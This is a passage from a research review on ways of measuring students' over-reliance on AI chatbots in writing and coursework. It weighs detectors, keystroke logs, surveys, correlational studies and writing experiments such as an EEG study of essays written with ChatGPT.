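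Sorting the text itself is harder. Madsen Hardy and colleagues used ChatGPT to help with the coding and measured its agreement with human coders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across the categories for prompts. It was only 0.40 to 0.66 for what the blue passages were used to do, such as summarize or analyze, so the researchers went back to human coders. A study that leaves this coding to an AI without checking it could easily get the proportions wrong.

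Both percentages may also be too low. Petrova (2026) explains in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that students volunteered their work after the semester, and that those who had relied most on AI may have withheld theirs. Some students may also have forgotten to mark passages in blue.

Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, avoided depending on students' own marking. They built a website with a text editor and a version of ChatGPT, and had 77 college students write an essay on it. The site recorded every query, keystroke, copy and paste, with the time of each. From such a record, researchers can calculate how much of an essay came from the chatbot:

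Pasted share = words pasted from the AI ÷ words in the essay

Keystroke records also show whether the student later rewrote the pasted words and how long the student spent reading before pasting, so they are more informative than a finished essay with the AI text marked in blue. But they miss some AI use, because a student who retypes the chatbot's text, or uses a second chatbot on a phone, has a pasted share of zero.

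More importantly, students can let AI do their thinking without pasting any of its text. Jelson and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT to choose a side on a divisive topic, which can let students avoid considering opposing views. In the furniture case, one student might ask which shops to close and then write the whole recommendation unaided. Another might paste in three paragraphs and then spend two hours checking them against the accounts. Measured by the share of pasted text, the second student would look far more dependent than the first.

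### Detectors and similarity scores

When researchers have only the finished essays, they can run them through an AI detector. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as predictable word choices, and typically estimate how much of a text an AI wrote. They can flag human writing as AI writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative), and developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, a Times Higher Education article, reports that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software, says it aims to keep false positives under 1%. To do so, Turnitin lets some AI writing through and does not report scores below 20%.

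Earlier detectors did much worse. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, describes two studies from 2023. In one, none of 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy. In the other, from Stanford, seven detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English writers. Detectors and chatbots have changed since then, so these figures can't be used to estimate current error rates, but they show why researchers need to test a detector on essays like the ones they are studying.

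Even a low false-positive rate matters when students wrote most of the essays themselves. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags nine of the 900 human essays, so about one flag in ten is wrong. At 10%, it flags 90 of them, and more than half of its flags are wrong. This is a serious problem for universities that use detectors to police coursework, and it can also distort research. If the false positives fall mostly on non-native speakers, researchers will conclude that international students rely more on AI. In Madsen Hardy and colleagues' small sample, however, students of English as a foreign language used less AI-generated text than their classmates.

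Even a perfect detector would measure only who wrote the words. Its score would be high for a student who keeps an AI paragraph after checking it thoroughly, but might be low for one who accepts a chatbot's argument without question and rephrases it.

Another approach is to measure how similar a class's essays are, on the theory that students who accept a chatbot's first suggestion will make similar arguments. In the simplest version, researchers divide the number of different words that two essays share by the number that appear in either. If two essays contain 600 different words between them and share 150, their similarity is 0.25. More advanced versions turn each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "shut the weakest branches" and "close underperforming shops" count as similar. With either method, researchers average the scores over all pairs of essays.

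Similarity scores have no false-positive rate, because there is no correct amount of similarity. Essays on the same case resemble each other even without AI, especially if the lecturer has supplied a template. Researchers therefore need a baseline of essays that comparable students wrote on the same assignment without AI. Even then, the score describes the group and can't identify which students relied on a chatbot. It can also miss over-reliance when students give the chatbot different instructions and accept whatever it writes.

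### Dependence questionnaires

The cheapest method is to survey students. Students rate how much they agree with statements about their AI use, and researchers average the ratings after reversing those for careful habits, so that a higher average indicates more over-reliance. After a programming task, Pitts and colleagues used four items to measure whether students had accepted suggestions without understanding them, questioned them before accepting them, habitually used them immediately, and checked them against their own knowledge.

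The same students had just faced six planted errors, so Pitts and colleagues could compare their self-rated over-reliance with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.355, so the ratings accounted for about 13% of the differences in behaviour. With only 50 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.58. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. However, that study counted following any recommendation, including correct ones, which are sensible to follow.

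Questionnaires may not produce much better results than these, because Pitts's students were describing a task they had just finished. Surveys often ask about a whole semester, so students must remember dozens of assignments and decide what counts as "often". The favoured answer is also easy to guess, as it is with self-ratings of critical thinking. Even so, fewer than half of the respondents in a King's College London survey said they regularly checked AI output, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026).

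Students also can't report over-reliance that they don't notice. Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident when the AI had misled them as when it had helped. In Pitts's experiment, the students who accepted more of the planted errors trusted the chatbot more afterwards and were more satisfied with it. A course survey that asks students whether an AI tool was reliable and helpful may therefore get the highest ratings from the students the tool misled most often.

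Questionnaires with "dependence" in the title may mix separate things, such as frequent use, uncritical acceptance and worry about losing one's skills. Pitts and colleagues asked students before the task about concerns such as becoming too dependent on AI, and the answers did not significantly predict who would accept the planted errors. A student who worries about dependence may use AI heavily, or may use it carefully because of that worry.

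### Why accuracy reveals less as AI improves

These measures are needed because checking whether students' work is correct does not show how they rely on AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are, and an invented example shows how much the two can differ.

Two students check an AI draft that contains 30 right claims and 10 wrong ones. Student A accepts 29 of the right claims and 7 of the wrong ones, while Student B accepts 24 of the right claims and 1 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong claims accepted, is 70% for A and 10% for B. But if accuracy means accepting right claims and rejecting wrong ones, A scores 80% (32 of 40 decisions) and B scores 82.5% (33 of 40). B's accuracy is only slightly higher because B catches nearly all of the wrong claims but also rejects six right ones.

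Now suppose a better model writes the draft and only one of the 40 claims is wrong. If both students accept right and wrong claims at the same rates as before, their expected accuracy changes a lot. The table adds a third student, who accepts everything without reading it.

| Student | Over-reliance | Accuracy with 10 wrong claims | Accuracy with 1 wrong claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 80% | about 95% |
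| B | 10% | 82.5% | about 80% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 75% | 97.5% |

The student who never reads the draft moves from last place to first. In practice, B would probably notice that the new model makes fewer mistakes and would reject fewer claims. But even a student who judged every claim perfectly would now score only 2.5 percentage points higher than the one who never reads the draft.

Over-reliance becomes harder to measure as models make fewer errors. If a draft contains only one wrong claim, each student scores either 0% or 100%, so researchers need many drafts or must plant errors that a good model would no longer make. Marcoccia and colleagues faced a version of this problem. The model they used got nearly all of their film questions wrong, but when they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only the hardest question defeated all three, and they often answered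 the others correctly.

Lecturers assign a case analysis so that students learn to do one. If only a correct report mattered, accepting nearly everything from a very accurate model could be sensible. As models make fewer errors, accurate coursework becomes weaker evidence that a student thought about it, and tests without AI become more important. To find out whether student A or B can analyse a struggling retailer, a lecturer has to give them a new case to work on without a chatbot.

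## Surveys, usage records and cohort comparisons

In the largest surveys of student AI use, students report how often they use AI, what they use it for and whether it worries them, but they take no test of their thinking. Self-reports are a reasonable way to find out how common AI drafting is, but students are poorly placed to judge how it affects their thinking.

### How many students use AI, and for what

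*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) presents the latest results of an annual British survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. A polling company questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the student population. The survey found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024.

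More students had asked AI to explain concepts (61%) or summarise an article (49%) than had generated text and edited it before including it in assessed work (a quarter). Another 12% had included AI text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Students were asked whether they had ever done these things, so the 12% could include someone who once pasted in a single sentence as well as someone who submits whole essays.

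Another British survey found lower overall use. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes research at Edinburgh Napier University in which almost a third of more than 6,000 students said they did not use AI in their studies. Part of the gap may come from what students count as "using AI". Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain a concept is included in Stephenson and Armstrong's 94%, but might tell another researcher that they don't use AI.

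Some students may also hide their AI use. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 67% of AI users said they would not use AI for an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it most or all of the time even when they knew they weren't allowed to. The true share is probably higher, since this answer means admitting to cheating.

The largest international survey, Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), draws on more than 45,000 responses from students and staff in 35 countries. According to The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI*, almost 90% of the students use AI in their learning, a figure closer to the British think tank's result.

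The Tech (2025), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked in more detail about writing in its November 2025 survey. Nearly half of the undergraduates who responded used chatbots and similar tools every day. More than 80% used them to study and understand course material, and more than half used them to complete coursework. But fewer than 15% used the output in essays, either directly or as a draft they revised heavily.

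MIT surveyed its students and teaching staff in spring 2026. Students at Sloan, MIT's business school, used AI significantly more than other students for every purpose (MIT, 2026). Across the university, students were less likely to have AI generate new text than to use it for coding, searching, summarising or revising their writing.

### What students and lecturers worry about

About two-thirds of the undergraduates in The Tech's survey were "very concerned" about over-reliance, and 90% were at least somewhat concerned. But only 14.5% of MIT's undergraduates responded. The true share who were very concerned could be anywhere from about 10%, if no one else was, to about 95%, if everyone else was, though neither extreme is likely. Students with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which could bias the results even though the respondents' subjects roughly matched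 those of the student body. The university's own survey has the same problem, with a response rate of 12%.

Fewer students report harm when asked about their own abilities. Digital Education Council's *AI Adoption Is Nearly Universal Among Students, But Confidence Is Not* (2026) covers a Latin American survey in which 65% were concerned that AI may make learning too shallow and discourage critical thinking and creativity. That question combines several worries, and students could agree because of what they see others doing. In Studiosity's *2026 global student wellbeing report* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 10,330 students, 44% of AI users agreed that using AI for written assignments was eroding their own critical thinking. Studiosity sells study support, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

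The share is lower again when students are asked about a more concrete loss. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, cites a global survey of more than 8,000 students. About 20% of those who used AI said they found it harder to solve problems without it. These surveys reached different students, so the wording explains only part of the difference. The question about solving problems without AI comes closest to measuring unaided performance, but students can answer it well only if they have recently tried to work that way.

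In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 49% of students said AI had improved their student experience and 16% said it had made it worse. Those who said it was worse often complained of losing skills, and one wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." A student who reported an improvement wrote that AI summaries and drafts left more time for "critical analysis and deeper understanding". Others spent the time they saved on friends and hobbies, so drafting with AI does not necessarily lead to more reading. The survey also found that 19% of students gave learning more with AI as a reason to use it, while 20% gave learning more without it as a reason not to.

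Lecturers are more pessimistic. *The AI Challenge* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 1,057 college teachers by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities. Of these teachers, 95% expected AI to make students over-reliant at least to some extent, and 90% expected it to diminish their critical thinking. These are predictions, but 48% also said that AI had already made their students' research worse, while 20% said it had made it better.

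The organisers call this survey non-scientific and warn against generalising from it. A quarter of the teachers never used generative AI, and 76% considered it cheating for a student to have AI write a first draft that the student then edits. Lecturers may also have a distorted view of the damage, because careless AI essays are easier to spot than those students have checked and reworked.

Students' worries are in any case a poor guide to their behaviour, as Pitts and colleagues found in their programming experiment.

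### What chat records add

Chat records can show how much students use AI for a particular task, while most survey questions show only how many students use it that way. Suppose a student asks AI 49 questions about the furniture case and then requests one paragraph for the report. In a survey, this student would tick the boxes for both explanations and generated text, as would a classmate who had AI write the whole report. In the chat records, requests for text would make up 2% of the first student's prompts and perhaps 90% of the classmate's.

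Fewer than a fifth of the prompts in the Boston University chat logs asked for writing, which fits the survey evidence that students use AI more for other kinds of help. But the logs came from volunteers in classes that taught ChatGPT use, and these students' habits are unlikely to be typical.

Universities that run their own AI systems could collect much larger records. MIT gives everyone on campus access to a range of models through a system called Parley, and its IT department could in theory see every request. The university's committee on AI in teaching noted that these logs might help instructors check whether students are meeting learning goals. It also noted that people ask chatbots about their health and relationships, and called for a clear policy on logging.

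Even a complete Parley log would not record much of students' AI use. The system gives each user up to $30 of credit a month, and several groups told the committee that they still pay for commercial models. If students know that the university can read their requests, those who want a finished essay have a good reason to use another tool.

### Studies that link AI use to thinking

A few researchers have measured whether heavier AI users think less critically. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people, not all of them students. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) summarise the survey's main result as a negative association between frequent AI use and critical thinking, with cognitive offloading linking them.

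In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

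Students who used AI more rated themselves lower on critical thinking, reflection and wanting to understand. The standardised coefficient for critical thinking was −0.41, so a student whose AI use was 1 SD above average tended to rate their critical thinking 0.41 SD below average. AI use therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in critical thinking ratings. The coefficients were −0.66 for reflection and −0.21 for wanting to understand. Neither experience with AI nor more years at university seemed to protect students from this pattern. Those who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to it.

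The critical thinking items covered openness to other perspectives and scepticism about claims. These are closer to the dispositions in the Delphi definition than to its skills, and no student had to evaluate an argument.

The questionnaire also appears not to have separated its subjects cleanly. Choudhuri and colleagues calculated the overlap between each pair of scales and treated any pair scoring below 0.90 as distinct. Reflection and trust in AI scored 0.84, close to that limit, although they ought to be very different. Critical thinking and wanting to understand scored only 0.07, although the researchers regard them as two parts of the same engagement with coursework. It is hard to believe that students who question evidence are barely more likely than others to want to understand it.

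Akgun and Toker asked 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, how they work with AI, and the results look more favourable. They measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had ever engaged in reflective or critical thinking while using AI for an academic task. Students who said yes also had to identify what they had done, such as checking the output against other sources. The table shows how some other answers correlated with a "yes".

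| What students reported | Correlation with "yes" |
|---|---:|
| Dividing and coordinating the work with AI | 0.173 |
| Reworking the AI's output | 0.143 |
| Familiarity with AI | 0.119 |
| Confidence in their own thinking ability | 0.099 |
| Letting the AI's draft shape their work | 0.098 |
| Confidence in working with AI | 0.080 |
| Seeing AI as credible | 0.027 (not significant) |

In the statistical model, familiarity with AI was linked to self-reported critical thinking only through the top two behaviours. Students who considered alternatives to the AI's suggestions and substantially changed them were more likely to say they had thought critically. This is weak support for the idea that reworking a draft is better than accepting it, because the correlation of 0.143 accounts for only about 2% of the differences between students. A link is also unsurprising, since reworking AI output and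 evaluating it are nearly the same activity.

More surprisingly, students who let the AI's draft shape their work were also slightly more likely to say yes. The word "ever" may explain this. A student who has used AI for 40 assignments has had 20 times as many chances to think critically about its output as one who has used it for two. Heavy users could therefore be more likely to say yes even if they think less critically each time. Choudhuri and colleagues asked about general habits in coursework, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

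Only one of the student studies used a test of critical thinking. In *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students’ Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, Dziubanovska and Maslii gave an adapted Watson-Glaser test to 210 first- and second-year economics students at West Ukrainian National University. The average score was 15.9 out of 26 (SD 2.5). Scores correlated at 0.586 with how often students said they checked AI output, and at 0.385 with their willingness to consult teachers or classmates when in doubt.

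The first of these correlations is suspiciously high. Each of the test's five parts contributes to the total score, yet none correlated with it above 0.561. It would be surprising if one question about checking AI output correlated with the total more strongly than any part of the test did.

The researchers' attempt to predict which students would score 18 or more also casts doubt on the correlation of 0.586 between test scores and checking. They used students' answers about checking, doubting and consulting, and their predictions reached 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If test scores and checking both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.586 should give about 0.78 from checking alone. Test scores and checking are probably related, but the 0.586 figure needs replication.

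Dziubanovska and Maslii collected data on students' test scores and how often they used AI, but didn't report whether the two were correlated. Their results therefore can't show whether heavier users were weaker thinkers. In the questionnaire, 114 of the 208 students who answered agreed that AI sometimes reduced their need to think independently.

Akgun and Toker summarise a 2025 survey in which Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output reported more. Students may differ from these workers because many are still learning the skills that would justify confidence in their own ability.

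### Why the correlations leave the cause open

Weaker critical thinkers may use AI more, which would give AI users a lower average score even if AI had no effect on their thinking. Suppose a university has 100 students who score 70 on a critical thinking test and 100 who score 50. If 30 of the stronger students and 60 of the weaker ones draft with AI, the AI users will average about 57 and the others about 63.

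Some evidence suggests that ability influences how people use AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice from a chatbot. A few minutes with a chatbot cannot have lowered the others' intelligence, so ability, or something related to it, must have affected how people used the advice. This is also the most plausible explanation of the Ukrainian result. General reasoning scores change slowly, so it is more likely that good reasoners check AI output than that a year or two of checking it improved their reasoning.

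Measuring offloading as a middle step, as Gerlich did, doesn't show what causes what. Suppose AI use correlates at 0.6 with offloading, and offloading correlates at −0.5 with critical thinking. If use leads to offloading and offloading weakens thinking, the correlation between use and thinking would be 0.6 × −0.5, or −0.30. It would be the same if weak thinkers offloaded more and therefore used more AI, or if a general habit of offloading both increased AI use and weakened thinking. Because all three explanations predict the same correlations, analysing those correlations can't show which one is right.

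Questionnaires have another problem when the same student reports both AI use and critical thinking. Some students may understate their AI use and overstate how carefully they think because they want to seem conscientious. If this tendency accounted for a quarter of the variation in each scale, it would produce a correlation of −0.25 even if AI use and critical thinking were unrelated. Choudhuri and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by checking whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in the answers. It explained 26.6%, well below their limit of 50%. That rules out an extreme case, but a much smaller bias could still account for a good part of a coefficient of −0.41.

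Students who report thinking less may be right about their effort without having lost any ability. Someone who has AI summarise three articles may reflect less on them that week, yet analyse a new case as well as ever in the exam. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use weakens students' intellectual habits, which leads to further reliance. They call this a "cognitive debt cycle". To test this, researchers would have to follow students over time and see whether those who used more AI in the autumn had fallen behind classmates who started out equally able by the spring. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed each student only once, and they acknowledge that their results show associations, not causes.

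### Comparing exam marks and cohorts

Exam marks and repeated tests could provide stronger evidence, because neither depends on what students say about themselves. If AI has weakened students' unaided work since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, supervised exam marks should have fallen relative to coursework marks. The invented marks below illustrate this pattern.

| Average mark | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
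|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coursework | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| Supervised exam | 60 | 57 | −3 |

The exams may also have changed, so these results don't establish that AI improved the coursework and weakened the students. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students agreed that their university had changed its assessment a lot in response to AI, and a few complained that it had made exams harder. Many British universities had also replaced traditional exams with 24-hour take-home papers, often open-book, during the pandemic, and some later switched back. Switching back would probably lower marks even without chatbots.

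A better comparison would use courses that kept their exam format and reused some questions. Researchers could compare courses where a chatbot can do most of the coursework with courses where it can't, such as those built around laboratory practicals. If exam marks fell by three points in the first group and one point in the second, only the two-point difference would be a plausible estimate of AI's effect, assuming nothing else affected the two groups differently.

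Universities could instead give the same critical thinking test to successive cohorts. The change in any one year is likely to be small, so each cohort would have to be large. Researchers would need about 1,570 students per cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 SD, and about 390 for a drop of 0.2 SD. Universities would also have to supervise the test and get students to take it seriously. If later cohorts tried less hard because the test didn't count towards their degree, their scores would fall even if they could think just as well as earlier cohorts.

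In August 2026, MIT's committee recommended that the university begin tracking AI use, campus engagement, student satisfaction and feedback from graduates. Its report lists "undermining student mastery and confidence" among the signs of AI's effects on campus, but none of the proposed measures would test students' thinking directly.

Researchers who start testing now will also find it hard to establish what students were like before AI. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 51% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI at school, up from 44% a year earlier. A first-year student's low score could therefore reflect habits formed before university. To distinguish these from habits formed at university, universities would have to test students when they arrive and again before they leave.

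## Experiments on what happens while students write with AI

A writing experiment can take an afternoon, while following students from arrival to graduation takes years. Researchers randomly assign students to write with or without a chatbot, so that weaker thinkers can't skew the comparison by choosing AI more often. They then compare how hard the students work, how well they argue and what they remember. Most of these experiments end soon after students finish writing, so they provide more evidence about the writing session than about what students can do later.

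### Three essays with an EEG cap

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a preprint (a paper released before peer review), reports the best-known experiment. The experiment compared three groups of 18 people over several months. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools.

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* describes the set-up. The participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. They had 20 minutes to write each essay, which answered a question such as "should we always think before we speak?" from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The ChatGPT group could use no other source of information, and the search group used Google without AI answers. Each participant wrote three essays and stayed in the same group for all of them.

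Participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which have electrodes that measure voltage changes on the scalp from brain activity. The researchers then calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. They calculated it separately for several brain rhythms, including theta, alpha and beta waves. They report that connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

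The difference in memory was easier to interpret. Just after submitting their first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from it, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and those who wrote without tools felt the most.

Eighteen of the 54 participants returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Everyone wrote on a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers call the possible long-term harm of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

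### Doubts about the brain data

In a commentary on the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the project but argue that its conclusions go further than its data support. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the less strict and more usual standard of an 80% chance, the same calculation gives roughly 100 participants, still nearly twice as many as the study had.

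The fourth session provides much weaker evidence. In a simple comparison of nine people with nine others, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, because only a large observed difference counts as statistically significant. Some analyses by essay topic used even fewer people, with two to four essays per group.

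A second problem is the number of tests. Kosmyna and colleagues compared the groups on many pairs of electrodes, with up to 1,000 separate analyses. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers say they corrected for this where multiple comparisons were involved. But Stanković and colleagues could not work out which tests Kosmyna and colleagues had corrected, how they had chosen the 1,000 analyses, or why they had left out one of the 55 people who completed the study.

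They also object to counting "significant connections", which are links between two electrodes that are significantly stronger in one group than in another. If group A is slightly but significantly stronger on 60 links and group B is much stronger on 40, group A has more significant connections, but group B could have stronger connectivity overall. The counts also don't all favour the group without tools, since the ChatGPT group appears to have had more significant connections in the beta band. In some bands, the ChatGPT group also had stronger connectivity than the search group.

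The paper gives conflicting accounts of recall in the fourth session. According to the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT. The discussion states the opposite, and the abstract also credits the people who switched to ChatGPT with better recall. These results can't support conclusions about recall until the researchers explain which version is right.

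Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) said in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, still described the study as a preprint. The team may have revised *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, since an index entry for it is dated 31 December 2025, but the abstract in that entry makes the same claims as the June version. The researchers do not appear to have published a reply to the commentary.

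### What connectivity can and cannot show

Even flawless EEG results would not show how well someone was thinking. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It can mean that a person is deeply engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that differences in the theta and alpha bands may reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

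Writing with a chatbot is also a different activity from writing alone. ChatGPT users spend part of the 20 minutes typing requests and reading the answers, while people without tools spend the time planning and composing sentences. Their brain recordings would probably differ even if both groups thought equally hard. The project website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists as a related limitation that the researchers did not divide the task into stages such as finding ideas and writing. They therefore can't tell whether connectivity was lower when people were choosing an argument or only when they were reading.

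The researchers have asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain rot", and Kosmyna says the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", which treats lower connectivity as worse performance.

Another problem with the fourth session is that the former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, while the comparison group had already written several. Their lower connectivity could be a lasting effect of using ChatGPT, or they could just have been less used to the task. They were also returning to a familiar topic, which may take different mental work from a new one, as the neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American. A control group that wrote a fourth essay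 on an old topic without switching tools would have helped to separate these explanations.

Connectivity rose in the people who switched to ChatGPT, which makes the results even harder to explain, because the three earlier sessions had linked ChatGPT with lower connectivity. Kosmyna suggests that it may matter when students start using AI, and some lecturers have turned this idea into a rule that students write before using it. The increase may also simply reflect the effort of comparing a chatbot's text with one's own earlier essay.

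### Forgetting a sentence one didn't write

The quoting result holds despite the criticism of the sample size, because a gap of 15 people to two is far too large to be due to chance. It also fits the generation effect. But it may show little more than that ChatGPT wrote many of the sentences.

The search group's results support this reading. These participants also relied on an outside tool, yet they could quote their essays as well as people who had no tools. If all outside help weakened memory, they should have done worse. Having to put what they found into their own words probably helped them remember it.

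Quoting a sentence is also different from understanding an argument. A student might forget the exact wording of the recommendation to the furniture retailer and still be able to defend closing the shops. The researchers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the preprint does not report the results.

Reports of ownership are also hard to interpret, because participants who said that an essay was only partly theirs may have been accurately describing who wrote it. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, saw a similar reaction in a pilot study of 13 Korean undergraduates. Several of the four students who used AI for both ideas and text said that the result did not sound like them. The two students who used it only for ideas said they had written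 in their own language. The groups are much too small to support a conclusion, but a larger study could divide the task in the same way to help identify which kind of help reduces ownership.

### Students' own reports of effort

*Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) summarises a randomised experiment by Georgiou (2025) in which some students had AI help with an academic writing task and others did not. The students who had help scored significantly lower on self-reported cognitive engagement, and Georgiou concluded that ChatGPT produces "more lazy thinkers".

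The scores came from a questionnaire in which students reported their own effort and attention. Students who hand over part of a task can be expected to report less effort, so the result confirms that they used the help. It doesn't show that they are "lazy thinkers", which implies a lasting trait, because Georgiou measured engagement in only one task.

In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The students then wrote a recommendation and justified it. Those who used ChatGPT reported a lower mental load but gave weaker justifications.

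According to cognitive load theory, an easier search should leave students with more capacity for weighing the evidence, the difficult part of this task. In this experiment, ChatGPT users either did not use that capacity or had poorer material to work with. Google users had to open several pages and deal with conflicting sources, while ChatGPT users could get a single tidy answer. Contrary to a common worry, ChatGPT users' recommendations were not significantly more alike than Google users'.

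The students used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current chatbot can search the web and present both sides in detail, so the quality gap may have shrunk or reversed. The lower mental load is more likely to have lasted, because newer chatbots are even easier to use.

### Thinner advice from the same facts

But better answers might not solve the problem. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, many of them online volunteers rather than students. In one, people used either a chatbot or ordinary web search to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for someone else.

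People who had used AI felt less invested in the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter and less original, and readers were less willing to follow it. The pattern held when both groups received the same core facts, one as an AI summary and the other as a set of web links, so poor information is unlikely to be the only cause. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more deeply when they have to find, compare and combine sources themselves.

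This is good evidence that a ready-made summary can lead to thinner writing. But the participants had little reason to care about gardening, and nobody was going to grade their advice. A student who needs a good mark might read the same summary and then keep researching. Thin advice also doesn't prove that someone has become worse at giving advice, since the same person might do much better the next day after an hour of reading.

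### A case study with the wrong tool

Business students in Madrid who used ChatGPT to solve a case gave much worse answers than students who used statistics software. Velasco-Bartolome and Ruiz-Campo (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Perceived Effort, and Critical Thinking*, randomly assigned 30 students who had finished a market research course to two groups of 15. One group could use only ChatGPT, and the other used SPSS, the statistics program they had learned on the course. The case had 13 questions about the company's problem, the right statistical methods, the calculations and what the results meant for the business.

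| Average, out of 10 | ChatGPT | SPSS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual mark | 1.72 | 4.91 |
| Mark students expected | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| Confidence in their answers | 4.21 | 4.31 |
| Reported effort | 5.50 | 7.15 |

When the case called for a simple average, 60% of the ChatGPT users got it wrong and the other 40% skipped it, while 93.3% of the SPSS users got it right. The last question asked for a profile of a typical customer based on the data. Ten ChatGPT users answered it, compared with seven SPSS users. Most of the ChatGPT users' profiles were plausible and well written but had little to do with the case, and the students accepted them.

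Velasco-Bartolome and Ruiz-Campo call this overconfidence "blindness to fraud". It resembles the illusion of mastery that Lira and colleagues looked for and did not find, but that illusion concerns what students can do alone, whereas the students here overestimated a piece of assisted work. Students who used SPSS slightly underestimated their marks.

The evidence on effort is much weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers measured effort by asking "how easy was it?", so it is unclear whether a high score means more effort or less. They also report an effect size of 3.228 for the gap, but that number matches the standard deviation (SD) of the ChatGPT group's answers. Their averages and SDs give a gap of about 0.6 SD, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time. They seem to have made the same mistake with the marks, but the corrected gap in marks is still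 very large, at about 1.4 SD.

The low marks reflect the choice of tool as well as the students' thinking, because the researchers replaced a program the students knew how to use with one that was bad at the calculations. Students using a current chatbot that runs its own statistical code might well score higher than the SPSS group while checking just as little, so the failure to check is the more important finding. The ChatGPT users sent an average of 46.9 messages, almost one a minute. Judging by their answers, they spent much of that effort getting the chatbot to respond and not enough checking whether its responses made sense.

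### "Metacognitive laziness"

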